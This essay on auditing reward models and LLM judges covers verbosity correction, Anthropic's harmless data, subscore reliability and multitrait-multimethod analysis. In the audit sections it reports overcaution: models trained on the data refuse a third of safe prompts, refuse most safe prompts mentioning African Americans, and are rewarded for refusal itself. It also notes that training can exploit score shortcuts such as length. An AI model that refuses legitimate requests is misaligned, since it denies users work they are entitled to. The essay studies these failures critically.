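R is the composite score, and each r′ is a head's score after a correction for verbosity. The weights g₁(x) to g₁₉(x) are never negative and sum to 1. The gate learned them from ten datasets of comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula, so a head gets a large weight on a given kind of prompt if that helps predict which response the raters chose.

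A large weight on "safety" for dangerous prompts is weak evidence that the label is accurate. If the head actually measured apologies, and raters preferred apologetic answers to those prompts, the gate would weight it just as heavily. Benchmark results have the same limitation. ArmoRM scored 92.2% on the safety category of RewardBench, a set of test comparisons for reward models, while the model that supplied its network scored 87.8%. That is a good result, but it measures the composite score rather than the safety head.

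The verbosity correction was necessary because Wang and colleagues found that most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity. They subtracted a multiple of the model's own verbosity score from each head's score:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with the verbosity score across UltraFeedback.

This removes a known problem, but what remains may not be the property the label names. Suppose a "safety" head gives one point for a long response and one for an apology, whether or not the response is dangerous.

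| Response | Original score | Verbosity | Corrected score (λ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, no apology | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, with apology | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Long, no apology | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long, with apology | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The corrected score has no correlation with verbosity, and it is now a perfect apology detector.

The correction might not hold for other data. Wang and colleagues chose λ for the safety head using UltraFeedback's general instructions, but verbosity and safety could be related differently on prompts meant to provoke harm. Even within UltraFeedback, a score could rise with verbosity on medical questions and fall with it on coding questions, and still show no correlation overall. The verbosity score also comes from a head, so any error in it passes into the scores it is used to correct. The penalty also sometimes removes a real difference in safety, since a safe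 answer about warfarin may have to be longer than a dangerous one to explain the risk.

### Two audits of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

The comparisons that trained ArmoRM's gate include 157,000 from a dataset Anthropic released in 2022. For the "helpful" part, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for assistance and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the "harmless" part, they tried to provoke the chatbot and picked the more harmful of two responses, so the other one became the preferred response. Anthropic gave the crowdworkers no definition of harm, hoping to get more varied data.

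The crowdworkers' prompts varied widely. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) found that some asked about violent crime, while one asked what the chatbot would write in alphabet soup. The auditors then read 4,200 of the preferred responses in the "harmless" part of the data. Only 11.8% refused on safety grounds or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the chatbot had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were presumably preferred because the alternative was worse. These categories leave room for disagreement. A second reading of 400 responses gave a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but the overall proportions barely changed.

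A model trained on such comparisons can learn that confusion is a good answer to a difficult question. To see whether this happens, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models directly on the data. After training on the helpful part alone, GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing. After training on both parts, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts but also 34% of safe ones, and "sorry" appeared in 20% of its responses instead of 0.1%. The refusal rates are probably inflated, because the test identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry" and would have counted "I'm sorry, I don't understand" as one.

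The two parts also differ in subject. The helpful part has a lot about cooking and holidays, while the harmless part has more about crime and more often uses words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish". Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the subject can't explain which one won. But a model can still learn from this difference to answer questions about cooking and evade questions that mention a minority. On safe prompts about discrimination, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. When the auditors removed every training prompt with an identity term, its refusal rate on all safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%. The rate for another of the three models hardly changed, so identity terms are at most part of the explanation.

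BeaverTails has a milder problem with failed answers. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a classifier on their own labels, and it marked 19% of the safe answers in BeaverTails as unhelpful. The classifier makes a fair number of mistakes, but ArmoRM's safety head was probably trained on many answers that were safe only because Alpaca had misunderstood the prompt.

Reading the data shows what a reward model could learn from it. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured what one did learn, by comparing two versions of a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Only the later version had trained on Anthropic's data. GPT-4 tagged the responses in all 160,800 pairs for features such as harmlessness, eloquence and refusal, and the researchers fitted this equation to the rewards:

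reward = α + β₁ × tag₁ + β₂ × tag₂ + … + error

Each prompt has its own α, so each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the prompt and the other tags stay the same. The longer version of the paper, *SEAL* (2024), gives the estimates in full. These are five of them:

| Feature | Points before training on Anthropic's data | Points after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
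| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

The later version's rewards ran from −8.5 to 6.2, so two points for harmlessness is a substantial effect in the intended direction. But a refusal added another 0.61 points even when the harmlessness tag was the same. Although this model returns one overall score, a "safety" score that behaved this way would partly measure refusal. The negative figure for coherence fits the finding that confused answers often won. It could also be a side effect of overlapping tags, since GPT-4 probably tagged most helpful answers as coherent too.

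These estimates depend on GPT-4's tags, which need the same scrutiny as any other ratings. On a 1% sample, tags from two smaller models mostly matched GPT-4's for harmlessness but hardly at all for eloquence. GPT-4 also seems to have tagged too many responses as harmless. It gave that tag to 94.2% of all preferred responses, leaving 5.8% as harmful. The "harmless" part makes up about a quarter of the dataset, so if Chehbouni and colleagues are right that 43.7% of the preferred responses in that part are harmful, the figure for the whole dataset should be at least 11%. GPT-4's instructions may explain the difference. GPT-4 had to judge whether the response was "harmless to the human", so advice on robbing a stranger could count as harmless because it does no obvious harm to the person who asked for it.

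In 26% of pairs, the reward model preferred the response that the crowdworker had rejected, even after training on the data. Poor choices by the crowdworkers may explain some of these disagreements. Revel and colleagues looked at pairs where GPT-4's tags favored one response. The tags matched the crowdworker's choice in 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model had agreed with the crowdworker, but in only 34% of those where both had disagreed. Either the crowdworkers chose badly in the second group, or GPT-4 and the reward model share a bias. This comparison leaves out the 73% of all pairs in which the tags favored neither response.

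Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword a 1% sample while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the crowdworkers fell from 74% to 71%, and it was more likely to switch to disagreeing when the preferred response had become less positive in tone.

### The surface-only test

An auditor can also test how much a label depends on form by hiding the meaning of the responses and checking how well a simple model still predicts the labels. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a paper mainly about testing judges, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used predictors limited to features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. They fitted the predictors on part of each dataset and measured their accuracy on the rest. They then repeated the procedure with shuffled labels to see how well a predictor could do by chance.

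The predictor should see the same thing as the scorer being examined. If it sees one response at a time, it can learn a rule like "responses over 300 words are good". If it sees both responses in a pair, it can also learn "the shorter one is better", which might predict the label even when good responses come in every length. The predictor should therefore see single responses when the data are ratings, like those behind ArmoRM's heads, and pairs when the data are comparisons, like those behind a Bradley–Terry model.

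Chen and colleagues tested five public datasets. In the four that contain comparisons, form alone predicted 55% to 67% of the labels, where guessing would get 50%.

| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Labels predicted from form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench | How the benchmark's makers built each pair | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | How the benchmark's makers built each pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the benchmark's makers built each pair | 62.4% |
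| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

The fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses, which form predicted only slightly better than chance. RM-Bench probably did well because its makers wrote every response in three styles, so style is a poor guide to the right answer.

Most of the leak in RewardBench comes from length. Picking the shorter response gives the right answer on 59.7% of pairs. Chen and colleagues trace this to a rule meant to stop reward models from succeeding by favoring long responses. The rule kept the correct response from being the longer one in most pairs, so a reward model can now score higher by favoring short responses.

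When form predicts a large share of the labels, someone could match that share without understanding the responses. If form predicts 67% of the votes in MT-Bench, for example, a judge's 67% agreement with those votes is no evidence that it reads for content. ArmoRM's overall score of 89.0 on RewardBench is far above what form achieved, so form of this kind can't explain all of it.

A high figure doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because shorter answers may be better on some prompts and a correct refusal is often brief. Chen and colleagues' theory predicts that human votes should be harder to recover from form than labels that follow from how a pair was built, yet MT-Bench's human votes had the highest figure. They conclude that either the theory is incomplete or the voters were largely choosing by length. If they were choosing by length, their votes accurately record what people like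 but are a misleading measure of factuality. The test also shows only that a reward model could have learned to rely on form, not that any particular model does.

A low figure doesn't rule out a problem with a dataset either, because the predictors only cover the features they were given. For example, a predictor based on a count of hedging words won't detect that a label depends on flattery.

When the figure is high, the auditor should separately check the pairs where form favors the incorrect response. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of the RewardBench pairs where the correct response is shorter, and on 60% of those where it is longer. Its overall accuracy would be 81%, but it would do little better than guessing when the correct response is longer.

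Chen and colleagues did not test BeaverTails or UltraFeedback, so the figures are not direct evidence about ArmoRM's "safety" or "truthfulness" heads. An auditor could run the test on both datasets. A predictor that reads only the question would be worth adding for BeaverTails, because a question about making a bomb may make an "unsafe" label likely regardless of the answer.

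## Check consistency and whether the score adds information

Once the auditor knows where the ratings came from, the auditor can calculate whether they support a separate score. Raters may disagree so much about a property that its score is mostly noise, or they may agree only because they are rating something another score already covers.

Exam publishers face the same problem when they split a result into subscores, such as algebra and geometry. Three American professional associations jointly publish a rulebook for them, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Under the 2014 edition, a publisher that invites people to interpret subscores must show that the subscores are reliable enough and measurably distinct from one another, according to the summary in *The Use of Multivariate Generalizability Theory to Evaluate the Quality of Subscores* (Jiang and Raymond, 2018).

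### How far the raters agree

HelpSteer2 makes a good worked example because its developers published most of the figures needed. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 people in the United States rate chatbot responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa:

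κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement between two raters) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa here weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. In the final dataset, kappa was 0.793 for correctness, 0.791 for helpfulness and 0.428 for coherence.

These figures describe single raters, and an average of three ratings is more reliable. Think of each rating as a true value plus an error. The "true value" is only the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, so if they would all fall for the same confident falsehood, the response has high "true correctness". The reliability of a single rating, r, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true values. Averaging k raters who err independently divides the error variance by k, which leads to the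 Spearman–Brown formula:

R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With three raters, correctness has a reliability of (3 × 0.793) / (1 + 2 × 0.793) = 0.920. Helpfulness has 0.919 and coherence 0.692. It would take ten raters to bring coherence to 0.88. (Strictly, r should be a correlation, but this kind of kappa is a close substitute if the raters use the scale in similar ways.)

The formula also works for repeated readings from a judge, but it only accounts for what changed between them. Running the same prompt five times and averaging reduces the randomness in the judge's output, but doesn't show whether the judge would reach different verdicts under a differently worded rubric. A reward model's head normally gives the same text the same score every time, so repeating the measurement would produce a perfect but meaningless reliability. The auditor has to reword the responses or retrain the head on a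 different sample of the ratings instead.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Noise makes two scores look less alike than the properties behind them. To estimate how the true values correlate, psychologists divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = r₁₂ / √(R₁ × R₂)

In HelpSteer2, coherence and helpfulness correlate at 0.498. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to 0.498 / √(0.692 × 0.919) = 0.62. This is still well below 1, so raters treated the two as different things.

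Correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.943. Correcting for their reliabilities (0.920 and 0.919) gives 0.943 / √(0.920 × 0.919) = 1.03, but no true correlation can exceed 1. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, note that this typically happens when one of the reliabilities is low, and people usually conclude that the subscore adds nothing. Both reliabilities are high here, so something else must have pushed the figure over 1.

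### Haberman's rule

A score can measure something distinct and still be too noisy to use. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes guidelines that check for both distinctness and noise with one comparison. A subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts its own true value better than the total score does.

A total score can predict a later subscore better than the earlier subscore does. Sinharay and colleagues show this with a test for prospective teachers, which they divided into short forms with ten mathematics questions and ten science questions each. The science score on one form had a correlation of 0.42 with the science score on another, while the total score on the first form had a correlation of 0.50 with that same science score. Including the mathematics questions improved the prediction because they doubled the amount of evidence and the two abilities are closely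 related.

Haberman's measure of success is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, which here is the share of the variation in true values that a score accounts for. For the score itself, this equals its reliability, R. For another score with independent errors, it equals r₁₂² / R, where r₁₂ is the observed correlation between the two. A little algebra turns the comparison into a simple test: the score passes if its reliability is higher than its correlation with the other score. (An exam total contains the subscore, so the full formula also has to remove the errors they have in common.)

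| Rating | Correlation with helpfulness | True variation predicted by the rating itself | True variation predicted by helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.943 | 0.920 | 0.967 |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 0.692 | 0.358 |

*A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) expresses the result as a ratio, which has to be above 1 for a score to add information. Coherence gets 1.93 and correctness 0.95, so only coherence adds information, even though people agreed on it less.

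This calculation assumes the published correlations are between averages of three ratings. If the researchers rounded the averages to whole numbers, the reliability of coherence could drop to about 0.57, which still passes. If the correlations were between single ratings, coherence would fail, because 0.428 is less than 0.498. Correctness fails in all three cases.

Subscores often fail this test. Sinharay and colleagues report a survey of 25 exams in which 16 had no subscore that passed. Simulations from the same research suggest that, to pass, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a corrected correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85. Personality questionnaires often need fewer items because they ask about narrow traits. By the same logic, a developer might get a more reliable score for "reveals a private address" than for "safety", even with fewer raters.

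### What the overlap means for a composite score

Wang and colleagues used their reward model to train a chatbot on this composite score:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

If the heads overlap as much as the ratings do, the formula in effect gives one quality a weight of 1.45 and coherence a weight of 0.45. Raising the "correctness" weight would then mostly increase the reward for whatever made raters call a response helpful. But someone reading the weights would think that correctness mattered most and that helpfulness was separate.

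Part of the overlap comes from how correctness is defined. The HelpSteer2 guidelines derive largely from those of the original HelpSteer, which defined correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors. That covers completeness as well as accuracy, and a complete, accurate answer is usually helpful. The ratings may be sensible under this definition, but "correctness" is then a poor name for a score meant to isolate false statements.

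The original data already showed that correctness alone predicts helpfulness almost as well as all four other ratings together. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found in *HelpSteer* that the four ratings explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness, and that each made a statistically significant contribution. But correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.8525, so it explained 72.7% by itself (0.8525 squared). Coherence, complexity and verbosity together added only 0.3 percentage points. With 37,000 responses, even a tiny contribution can be statistically significant.

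### When the same people rate both properties

The formulas above assume that a rater who is too generous about correctness is no more likely than anyone else to be too generous about helpfulness. But the same people rated both, and a good general impression of a response can raise every rating it gets, an effect psychologists call halo. Such shared errors would inflate the 0.943 and could explain the impossible 1.03. With more than 21,000 responses, chance is unlikely to explain the 1.03.

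The observed correlation has two parts:

r₁₂ = ρ √(R₁ × R₂) + c √((1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂))

ρ is the correlation between the true values and c is the correlation between the errors. With the HelpSteer2 figures, this becomes 0.943 = 0.920ρ + 0.080c. Since ρ can't exceed 1, c must be at least 0.29. If c is 0.5, ρ is 0.98. Even if the errors are identical, ρ is still 0.94, which means that correctness and helpfulness share at least 88% of their true variation.

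This changes the result under Haberman's rule. If c is 0.5, helpfulness predicts 0.886 of the variation in true correctness, less than the 0.920 that the correctness rating predicts, so correctness passes. I think it's safe to conclude that these raters treated correctness and helpfulness as nearly the same thing. The published figures are too close to determine whether the small remaining difference justifies a separate score.

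The effect of data cleaning on rater agreement is some evidence of shared errors. In the last cleaning step, the researchers dropped the samples where raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, about 10% of the total. Agreement on helpfulness naturally rose, from 0.706 to 0.791. Agreement on correctness rose almost as much, from 0.715 to 0.793, although the filter didn't use correctness ratings. Agreement on complexity barely changed, from 0.416 to 0.427. So raters who disagreed about whether a response was helpful also tended to disagree about whether it was correct. A halo effect would produce this, but so would responses containing facts that only some raters knew.

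Anyone with the individual ratings could avoid the problem by comparing ratings from different people. If Ana's correctness ratings predict Ben's correctness ratings better than Ana's helpfulness ratings do, correctness adds information, and Ana's mood can't explain the result. For a reward model, the auditor can write two versions of each response that mean the same thing. If the "safety" score adds information, the "safety" score of one version should predict the "safety" score of the other better than the first version's "helpfulness" score does. This comparison removes errors tied to one wording, but not a bias that affects both versions.

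### What filtering does to agreement

The cleaning also makes the raters look more consistent than a new group would be. When the first three raters disagreed strongly about helpfulness, the researchers recruited two more and kept the three ratings that agreed best. For example, ratings of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4 would become 2, 2 and 3. The researchers also removed raters who often disagreed with others. Altogether, about half of the annotations never reached the final dataset.

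At the start of the project, kappa for correctness was 0.472. Three ratings of that quality have a combined reliability of 0.73, compared with 0.92 in the final data. Some of the improvement was real, because the researchers clarified the guidelines, for example on whether coherence should take earlier turns into account. But some of it came from deleting disagreement, and the published figures don't separate the two effects. A developer who gives three new raters the same guidelines shouldn't expect a reliability of 0.92.

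The deleted cases may also be the ones that matter most. If raters split over a medical answer because only some noticed an error, dropping the answer raises agreement but removes a useful test of "correctness".

### Limits of the rule

A score that passes Haberman's rule may still be too noisy for the way people use it. Developers often care about the gap between two scores, for instance to decide whether the warfarin answer needs more accuracy or more caution. The gap contains the errors of both scores but loses whatever they have in common. If the developer first rescales both scores to have the same standard deviation, the reliability of the gap is:

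(average of the two reliabilities − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

For coherence and helpfulness, this gives (0.805 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498) = 0.61, so about 39% of the variation in the rescaled gap is noise. Without rescaling, the reliability would be about 0.79, largely because helpfulness ratings vary about twice as much as coherence ratings and so dominate the gap. Jiang and Raymond studied an index that extends this idea to any number of scores. In their simulations, many sets of subscores passed Haberman's rule even though the index was only in the 0.50s to 0.70s.

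A score that fails the rule can also be worth keeping. Jiang and Raymond imagine two exam scores that correlate at 0.90. Half the candidates then take a course that raises one of their scores by half a standard deviation. The correlation falls only to 0.873, even though the change in scores is considerable. Similarly, suppose an update makes a chatbot's medical answers less accurate but just as pleasant to read. Its "factuality" and "helpfulness" scores could remain almost as closely correlated as before, while a drop in the average "factuality" score on medical questions revealed the problem. Before deleting a redundant score, the developer should compare averages for different topics and versions of the chatbot. Redundancy in today's responses is also weak evidence of what will happen once training starts to exploit one of the scores, which can happen even when judges agree.

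Another option is to combine the weak score with the total. In the teacher test, a weighted average of the science score and the total predicted 0.83 of the variation in true science knowledge, compared with 0.72 for the science score alone and 0.79 for the total alone. This makes sense for estimating a student's ability but is less attractive for an audit, because blending "helpfulness" into "correctness" would raise the correctness score whenever a response became more helpful for reasons unrelated to correctness.

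Small samples can also reverse a close verdict. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method uses sample estimates without allowing for sampling error. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to apply standard significance tests to the comparison. An auditor with a few hundred responses should probably use these tests.

### Does a wide spread of ratings mean a bad score?

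Often the auditor has only one set of ratings from one judge, so there is no agreement to calculate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, looked for a warning sign in how widely the ratings were spread. They had Llama 3 70B rate pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination and respecting privacy. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of the ratings:

H = −Σ p log p

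Here p is the share of responses that get a given rating. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating, and highest if all ratings are equally common.

The researchers then checked how often each rule gave the higher rating to the response people preferred. Rules with higher entropy did worse. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on Anthropic's data, −0.96 on another safety dataset and −0.93 on the two combined. Li and colleagues suggest that widely spread ratings resemble random guessing. They therefore weight each rule in their composite score in proportion to e^(−H/2), where H is the rule's entropy. Two rules with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 would get weights of 0.62 and 0.38.

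The pattern is strong for these ten rules, but entropy can't be a general measure of quality. A judge that correctly marks half the responses safe and half unsafe produces more entropy than one that marks everything safe, yet only the first is useful. Li and colleagues also offer a proof that high-entropy rules get almost no weight in training, but it assumes the point in question, that such a rule doesn't rate correct responses above incorrect ones.

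Accuracy here also means predicting which response people preferred overall. A "privacy" rule could detect every privacy violation and still do badly on this measure, because most pairs of responses don't differ in privacy. It might then get a low weight, and an outside reviewer could wrongly conclude that the developer didn't care about privacy. ENCORE's method may well build a good composite score, but it doesn't test whether each rule measures what it is named for.

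### Reliability also depends on the responses

A more traditional statistic can mislead in a similar way. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every item was known. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge's KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items in a test rank the things being tested, was 0.522, which would be poor for an exam. The correct verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.523, so a judge that made no mistakes would have scored almost the same.

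The judge was wrong on 4.7% of the items. In simulations with that error rate, Zhu could move KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 is low when the answers are about equally good, because even rare errors then account for most of the variation in scores. A wider range of answer quality can also give a worse judge about the same KR-20 as a better one. A judge with a 10% error rate got 0.451 in one simulation, and a judge with a 20% error rate got 0.457 in another. Zhu found a published paper that treated a related reliability figure below 0.7 as a sign that a model was incapable of judging.

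The same effect probably explains the low agreement on coherence in HelpSteer2. A kappa of 0.428 makes it look as though people struggled to rate coherence. But the average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, so most responses had little room to differ. The size of a typical error can be estimated from the reliability and the standard deviation of the averaged ratings:

error of one rating = √(3 × (1 − R) × SD²)

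This is √(3 × 0.308 × 0.649²) = 0.62 points for coherence and √(3 × 0.080 × 1.269²) = 0.62 points for correctness, so the raters were about equally precise on both. They agreed more about correctness because the responses differed about twice as much in correctness as in coherence. The same raters could have had a much higher kappa for coherence if they had rated a weaker chatbot that often rambled.

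A reliability figure therefore needs to be reported with the spread of the scores, and an auditor shouldn't use it to compare judges that scored different responses. Zhu recommends also calculating the same statistic on correct verdicts, where they are available, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects an item. Claude Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A developer could use those figures to rewrite the five items and allow for the judge's leniency, but couldn't do either with only a KR-20 of 0.522.

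## Compare the same label across different scorers

When one judge's "safety" and "factuality" scores rise and fall together, safe responses may really be more factual, or both scores may reflect the judge's general preference for some responses. Distinguishing these explanations requires more than that judge's scores.

In 1920, Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, and he suspected a halo effect because the figure seemed too high to be true. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, replaced this appeal to common sense with a procedure. The investigator measures at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations among the scores in one table.

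In one of their examples, children rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty. The two ratings correlated 0.74, almost as high as their reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.80. Scores on a word-association test of courtesy correlated 0.13 with the classmates' ratings of courtesy and 0.14 with their ratings of honesty, so the two methods shared almost nothing specific to courtesy.

### A worked matrix

In this invented example, one group of people rates 400 responses for safety, another group rates them for factuality, and a judge gives both scores in a single reply. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

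| | People: safety | People: factuality | Judge: safety | Judge: factuality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People: safety | (0.75) | | | |
| People: factuality | 0.38 | (0.70) | | |
| Judge: safety | 0.55 | 0.35 | (0.97) | |
| Judge: factuality | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.80 | (0.95) |

The same-label correlations are 0.55 for safety and 0.40 for factuality. Campbell and Fiske's rules compare them with the rest of the table.

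| The same-label correlation should be | Safety (0.55) | Factuality (0.40) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well above zero | Passes | Passes |
| Higher than correlations between different labels from different scorers (0.37 and 0.35) | Passes | Barely passes |
| Higher than the correlation between the people's two ratings (0.38) | Passes | Barely passes |
| Higher than the correlation between the judge's two scores (0.80) | Fails | Fails |

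They also expect the labels to show the same pattern of correlations whoever scores them. Testing this takes at least three labels. For example, if people's safety ratings correlate more strongly with their factuality ratings than with their brevity ratings, the same should be true of the judge's scores.

The narrow passes for factuality are weak evidence. With 400 responses, the gap between 0.40 and 0.37 has a standard error of about 0.05, and distinguishing a gap that small from zero would take more than 4,000 responses. A low same-label correlation also doesn't show which scorer is wrong. For example, the human raters may have scored factuality without looking anything up.

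An auditor should calculate the same-label correlation for every label, because a judge can agree with people about one property and not another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's ratings of 300 samples of chatbot behavior with ratings from a group of judges. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference.

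The most suspicious figure in the invented matrix is the 0.80 correlation between the judge's safety and factuality scores. If it reflected a real link between the two qualities, they should also correlate strongly when different scorers rate them, but those correlations are only 0.35 and 0.37. The people's noisier ratings can't explain the difference, because after correction for unreliability the judge's two scores correlate 0.83 and the correlations across scorers are still only 0.42 and 0.44. Campbell and Fiske treat a gap like this as a sign of method variance, of which halo is one form.

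### Good responses may really be good in several ways

A developer could object that safety and factuality go together in real life. A chatbot that knows more about medicine will probably answer the warfarin question both more safely and more accurately. The matrix allows for this and can even estimate how strong the link is. If people and the judge make unrelated errors, the correlation ρ between true safety and true factuality is:

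ρ = √[(0.37 × 0.35) / (0.55 × 0.40)] = 0.77

The numerator is the product of the correlations between scorers for different labels, and the denominator is the product of those for the same label. Flaws in any of the four scores shrink both products by the same factor, so that factor cancels out.

The developer is therefore right that the two properties overlap a lot. But the judge measures both imperfectly, so its scores should show only part of that overlap. If the people's ratings are free of halo, which is plausible because different people rated each property, the correlation to expect between the judge's two scores is:

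(0.37 × 0.35) / 0.38 = 0.34

The other 0.46 comes from something that affects both of the judge's scores but not the people's ratings.

This calculation depends on whether the same people rated both properties. If they had, and halo accounted for 0.10 of the 0.38 correlation between their ratings, the judge's expected correlation would rise to 0.46, leaving 0.34 unexplained.

Influences that people and the judge share are harder to deal with. If both give fluent writing higher scores, fluency raises every correlation between their scores and looks like a real link between the properties. For example, if fluency added 0.25 to each of those four correlations, the true correlation between safety and factuality would be 0.52 rather than 0.77.

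Campbell and Fiske discuss a similar case, a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge with questions in both words and pictures. In one analysis, a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation. The factor could have reflected workshop experience or just skill at multiple-choice tests, since both versions used that format. They said it would remain "uninterpretable" until someone added more distinct methods and traits. For factuality, a program that looks up each claim could be such a method, provided it doesn't rely on a similar judge to decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

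The auditor can compare same-label with different-label correlations even when scorers share some influences, because a general tendency to reward fluency raises both. In the invented matrix, safety's same-label correlation is 0.19 above the average different-label correlation, and factuality's is 0.04 above. So the judge's "safety" score probably reflects something specific to safety, but there is hardly any evidence that its "factuality" score reflects anything specific to factuality.

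### What factor analysis adds

The rules show that the judge has a problem but not how much of each score the problem affects. Factor analysis can estimate this by explaining the correlations through a few unobserved influences, called factors. A score's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are related. If the factors are uncorrelated, the squared loading is the share of the score's variation that the factor explains.

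In confirmatory factor analysis, the investigator chooses the factors in advance. For the invented matrix, they could be safety, factuality and a general impression that affects both of the judge's scores equally but none of the people's ratings. The solution divides the variation in the judge's scores like this:

| Judge's score | Named property | General impression | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
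| Safety | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| Factuality | 39% | 46% | 15% |

The "factuality" score reflects the judge's general impression more than factuality. But these percentages depend on the assumptions about the human ratings. The model has six unknowns and six correlations, so it would have fitted almost any similar matrix perfectly, and its good fit is not evidence that it is right.

More labels and scorers would make the model testable but bring other problems. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the classic model, with a factor for every trait and every method, often fails to produce a usable solution. This happens even with data simulated to fit the model, and experts disagree about which simpler model to use instead.

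As a compromise, they suggest collecting several measures of each trait by each method, using factor analysis to remove measurement error, and then applying Campbell and Fiske's rules with significance tests. For a judge, the measures could be three or four differently worded safety criteria. This is probably the most practical option for an auditor, because it still produces a table of correlations that other people can check.

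### Scorers that make the same mistakes

The matrix can reveal method variance only if the methods differ. Campbell and Fiske describe the independence of methods as a matter of degree. Agreement is reliability when the methods are very similar and evidence of validity when they are very different.

Comparing two heads on the same network mostly tests reliability rather than validity. ArmoRM's two helpfulness heads, for instance, learned from different raters but use the same frozen representation, so they share its flaws.

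*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gave five open-weight judges identical material and found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for differences in how they used the scale. A panel of five judges may therefore provide far fewer than five independent opinions.

Using related judges can even make a bad score look good. Suppose the auditor in the invented example replaces the people with a sibling of the judge. The two judges' scores correlate 0.85 when the labels match and 0.75 when they differ, and each judge's own two scores still correlate 0.80. The same-label correlation is now the highest, so the scores pass every comparison. The small gap between 0.80 and 0.75 also suggests hardly any method variance, although both judges could be scoring mostly on general impression.

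Choosing judges from different companies may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared inexpensive judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, on nine sets of responses that people had already rated. On all seven sets with graded scales, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, the average quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people.

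Noisy human labels or strictness shared by all the judges could produce this pattern, so Rao and Callison-Burch looked at 84 of Jev's most confident errors on those seven sets. The other judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts. If their errors were independent, the figure would have been 50.3%, after accounting for how often each judge tends to give that answer. Human raters had disagreed about many of these responses, so some of the labels may have been wrong. Still, it would be unwise to count these judges as separate methods, and at least one scorer in the matrix should be something other than a language model.

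### Do a judge's criteria collapse into one?

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. Four judges compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model. In a single reply, a judge had to say which answer was better on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. Although the rubric prohibited mixing the criteria, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93 in the main comparison, averaged over the four judges.

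These figures show that the criteria added little separate information about those models. They can't establish that halo was the cause, because they compare different labels from the same scorer and include no human ratings. The models also ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model that is likely to be worse on almost every criterion.

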